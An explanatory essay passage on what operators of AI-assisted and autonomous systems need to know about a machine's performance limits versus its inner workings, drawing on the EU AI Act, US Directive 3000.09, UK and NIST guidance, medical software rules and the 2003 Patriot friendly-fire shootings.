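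Some untested situations look ordinary. When the drone's software is updated, the new version has no performance record, even in clear weather, until somebody tests it. The operator can't see this by looking at the sky, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs won't help, because the pictures haven't changed. She needs a notice that the software is new and hasn't yet been tested in her conditions. Such a notice is easy to provide and doesn't require explaining how the software works.

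Advice not to rely on a general-purpose model in untested situations is nearly useless, because most requests are new in some respect and a user who followed the advice strictly would hardly use the model. An account of how the model works does not help the user decide when to rely on it either, since "it predicts likely continuations" is true of both its right and wrong answers. Checking the answer itself usually works better, where the user is able to do it.

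A direct test of the argument would put two groups of operators in the same untested situations. One group would know how the machine works, and the other would know only which conditions had been tested. The machine would have to work well in some of the situations, because otherwise the second group could get a perfect score by always refusing to use it.

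## What law and military policy require operators to know

Manufacturers have a commercial reason not to disclose a machine's weaknesses, and an army in a hurry may start using a machine before anyone has taught the operators where it fails. Lawmakers and defence ministries have therefore written rules about what operators need to know. Most of these rules require information about the machine's performance and limits. They require explanations of its reasoning less consistently, and often do not specify who should receive them.

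### Instructions under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It divides duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not cover the surveillance drone, but the drone's figures still help illustrate what the Act requires.

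The provider must supply instructions for use. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires these to state the system's expected accuracy and "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect it. When appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people and specify what input data it needs. The instructions must also describe any changes to the system that the provider had already planned when it was first assessed.

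Two other clauses concern explanation, and both begin "where applicable", a qualification that the clause on accuracy lacks. One covers the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The other covers information that helps deployers interpret the output and use it appropriately. Recital 72, an introductory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, goes further and states that the design should let deployers understand how the system works. Courts use recitals to interpret EU law, but a recital creates no duty by itself.

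Even the accuracy clause may not give an operator all the information she needs. Suppose the drone's maker wrote: "Accuracy in tests: 95%. Fog may reduce accuracy." This gives an accuracy level and a circumstance that may affect it, which is arguably all the clause requires. But the operator could not tell whether fog reduces accuracy to 90%, above her threshold of 80%, or to 20%, far below it. Because the article also requires "complete" and "clear" information, a regulator could insist on a figure for fog, but the article does not expressly require a list of untested conditions.

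### Oversight and the right to an explanation

The next article concerns the people who oversee the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider has to supply it in a way that enables them, as appropriate and proportionate, to do five things:

- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for unexpected performance
- remain aware that people tend to rely on machines too much
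- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely.

The first ability depends mainly on performance information. The second helps least with a particular case, because it doesn't show an operator which labels to doubt. The third may involve internal explanation, but the text only mentions taking account of the interpretation tools "available".

For systems that identify people at a distance, such as by their faces, the Act also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions allowed in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Checking each output this way can catch errors in conditions that nobody has tested, provided the two people don't make the same mistake as the machine.

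Article 86 gives people affected by a decision a separate right to an explanation. For example, a job applicant rejected with the help of a high-risk system can ask the employer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That explanation comes after the decision and helps the applicant challenge it, but it does not help the recruiter decide whether to accept the system's next recommendation.

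Articles 13 and 14 of the EU AI Act do not yet apply. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Article 113* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but the requirements for high-risk systems start later. The site's *Article 13* page gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for systems classed as high-risk under Annex I, which lists EU product-safety laws. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed the schedule, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* reflects the change.

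### The US directive on weapons

The main US military policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that can select and attack targets by themselves, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It excludes unarmed aircraft, so it doesn't cover the surveillance drone either. An armed version that pointed out tanks but let the operator choose the target would count as semi-autonomous.

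For both types, the armed services must certify that operators have been trained. They must also review the training periodically to ensure that operators and commanders understand the "functioning, capabilities, and limitations" of the weapon's autonomy in realistic conditions, including when an enemy interferes. "Functioning" could include how the software reaches its outputs, but the directive doesn't define the word.

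The controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, give clear feedback on the system's status, and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. They can meet the first requirement by, for example, indicating which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take. These requirements are meant to help operators make informed decisions about attacking targets, and they don't mention the system's reasoning.

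A separate paragraph requires technologies and data sources to be "explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, notes that this clause was new in the 2023 version and links it to the difficulty of explaining deep neural networks. The relevant personnel might be operators, but they might equally be the engineers or auditors who examine the system beforehand.

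The directive is more detailed about testing. Testers must use realistic conditions and allow for an enemy who adapts. After the first operational tests, they must check that later changes have not weakened critical safety features, and the services must monitor whether a new environment calls for more testing. These rules partly address updates that change where a machine makes errors. But the directive sets no accuracy threshold, and officials decide whether the measures provide the "sufficient confidence" it requires.

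Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, who must verify before deployment that operators and commanders are using adequate training. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it for other weapons when there is an urgent military need.

### A directive under revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for rigorous testing, but also for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed review cycle. The deadline was 3 September, but the department does not seem to have announced a new version, so the 2023 text remains the best guide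 to the policy.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary that the update would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians if it significantly reduced safeguards and disrupted rigorous reviews. He asked how the new text would prevent autonomous weapons and AI targeting advice from causing attacks on US troops.

The operator's role may also change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, describes a revised targeting doctrine that envisages AI starting actions while people monitor them. According to the doctrine, people currently start the actions. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. But an operator who has to interrupt an action under way may have no time to consult a table of failure conditions, so she would need to know them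 beforehand.

### How much operators should know about the workings

British guidance distinguishes more clearly between what operators and developers need to know. *How much understanding is sufficient?*, a discussion tool for project teams created with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, recommends that operators have practical knowledge of a system's behaviours, fail states and operational limits. Developers need deeper technical knowledge, including the model's architecture and where its data came from. Supervisors need a broader view of performance and risk than operators do, and decision-makers above them also need to understand governance and ethics. The tool does not replace JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on AI.

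*Ethically Aligned Design*, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2019, goes further by recommending that operators understand how systems reach decisions and what information and logic the systems rely on. But it treats knowing when to question or overrule a system as even more important. The two documents therefore agree on the operator's most important task but differ on how much of the machine's reasoning she should know to do it.

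Daniel Eichler, a military pilot, and Ronald Thompson, a data engineer, argue in War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile* that operators should know more. They imagine a soldier whose small drone reports three men ahead and rates them 59% likely to be hostile, based on their location, activity and appearance. They say he should understand roughly how the software reaches its answer, though he doesn't need the mathematics of neural networks. He might then notice a factor the software has left out.

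A list of the software's inputs might be enough for that purpose. If he knows that local fighters wear a particular style of clothing, he needs to find out whether the software uses that information, which is a much smaller question than how it combines all its inputs. He also needs to know whether the 59% is calibrated, as Eichler and Thompson assume it is.

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2023 for voluntary use, recommends providing both kinds of knowledge. Organisations should explain the model and interpret its output in context. They should also document the system's knowledge limits, and define and assess how operators become proficient with its performance and trustworthiness. Like the British tool, the framework links operators' competence mainly to how the system performs.

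### Medical software

US medical law gives explanation an unusual role. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals is not regulated as a medical device. One condition is that the professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for this exemption.

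This exemption makes sense if the clinician can check the reason. A reminder that two drugs interact badly meets that condition if it cites the evidence. A risk score with a list of the patient's most influential test results might appear to meet it, but the list wouldn't show whether the score was right.

For AI that does count as a device, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put more weight on performance in advisory draft guidance in January 2025. It recommended that labels describe the model's inputs and outputs, its known limitations, and how well it performs, including for relevant groups of patients. It suggested a model card as one way to present this information.

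A separate federal rule from 2024 covered prediction tools supplied with certified health-record software. Developers had to give users access to details such as how the tool had been validated and which uses to avoid. In December 2025, the health department proposed removing these requirements, partly to reduce the burden on developers.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries twice shot down friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between the two incidents, an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, but nobody was hurt.

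In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its inquiry into the Tornado. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria were broad because they were based on missiles from around the world instead of the threat in Iraq, and the Tornado matched them as it descended towards the airfield. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

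The inquiry described the crew as fully trained. But their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats, not on recognising false alarms. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

A single sentence could have warned the crew that an aircraft descending towards them might look like a missile until it turned. This warning states a failure condition, but it also follows from how the software classified targets. As with the StarCraft helper, explaining the rule would have taught the crew when to expect a mistake. The decision would still have been hard, because waiting could have been fatal if the target had been a real missile.

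Better knowledge of the software's limits would have dealt with only one of several causes. The Tornado's identification equipment, which answers coded radio signals to show that an aircraft is friendly, had probably failed. The battery had no codes for one of the identification modes. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace that might have helped them recognise the aircraft. The inquiry also faulted the rules for engaging anti-radiation missiles.

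In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its own review, which found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators learned to trust its software. This approach suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq's attacks were light. Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights.

With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate matters. Suppose the system detected all nine real missiles but mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, an invented rate. About four of its missile alarms would be false, or nearly a third of the total. If 900 missiles were fired instead, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false at the same error rate. A crew therefore needs to know how common real threats are as well as how the machine performs in tests.

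The review also found that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many earlier exercises. The military had seen this problem before the war and had not fixed it. The board recommended giving operators more control and changing the software, displays and training to support it.

Eichler and Thompson include fire control among the simpler systems that operators can trust without understanding how they work. The Patriot shootings are a strong counterexample. Those crews needed practice at recognising when Patriot's classification might be wrong, rather than a course in software.

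### From a manual to a capable operator

In Eichler and Thompson's experience, US government users may get a highly technical operator's guide but little teaching on how the software works. They compare this to putting a pilot in an unfamiliar cockpit with the advice "Pull back and trees get smaller." A pilot with a technical question can ask an experienced mechanic, but software users often have nobody to ask, because contractors build and maintain the software. Eichler and Thompson therefore propose giving units "application translators", service members who know the software well enough to teach it, fix problems and report users' experience to developers.

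The Pentagon is short of staff to teach its guidelines on responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six projects had identified risks in operational use, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage. Officials also wanted more access to people who understood the guidelines, but the Pentagon office that helps teach them had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

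The White House's June order also called for a national security curriculum on AI's capabilities and limitations within 120 days. A general course could teach an operator what calibration means or why updates matter, but not that a particular program mistakes trucks for tanks in fog.

Most of the rules specify what others must give the operator, but few specify what the operator must be able to do with it. Article 26 of the EU AI Act goes beyond the manual by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The US directive requires certificates of training, but a certificate can show that operators attended without showing that they recognise the machine's failures. The low quiz scores of Bowers and colleagues' model-card readers suggest that reading a document doesn't ensure this either.

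An employer or commander could test the skill directly. A Patriot crew might see a mix of missiles and friendly aircraft that resemble them, with a minute to decide on each. A radiologist could review a set of scans that includes some the software is known to have misread. The examiner would compare their decisions with the best ones possible given the information on the screen, and repeat the test after each major software update.
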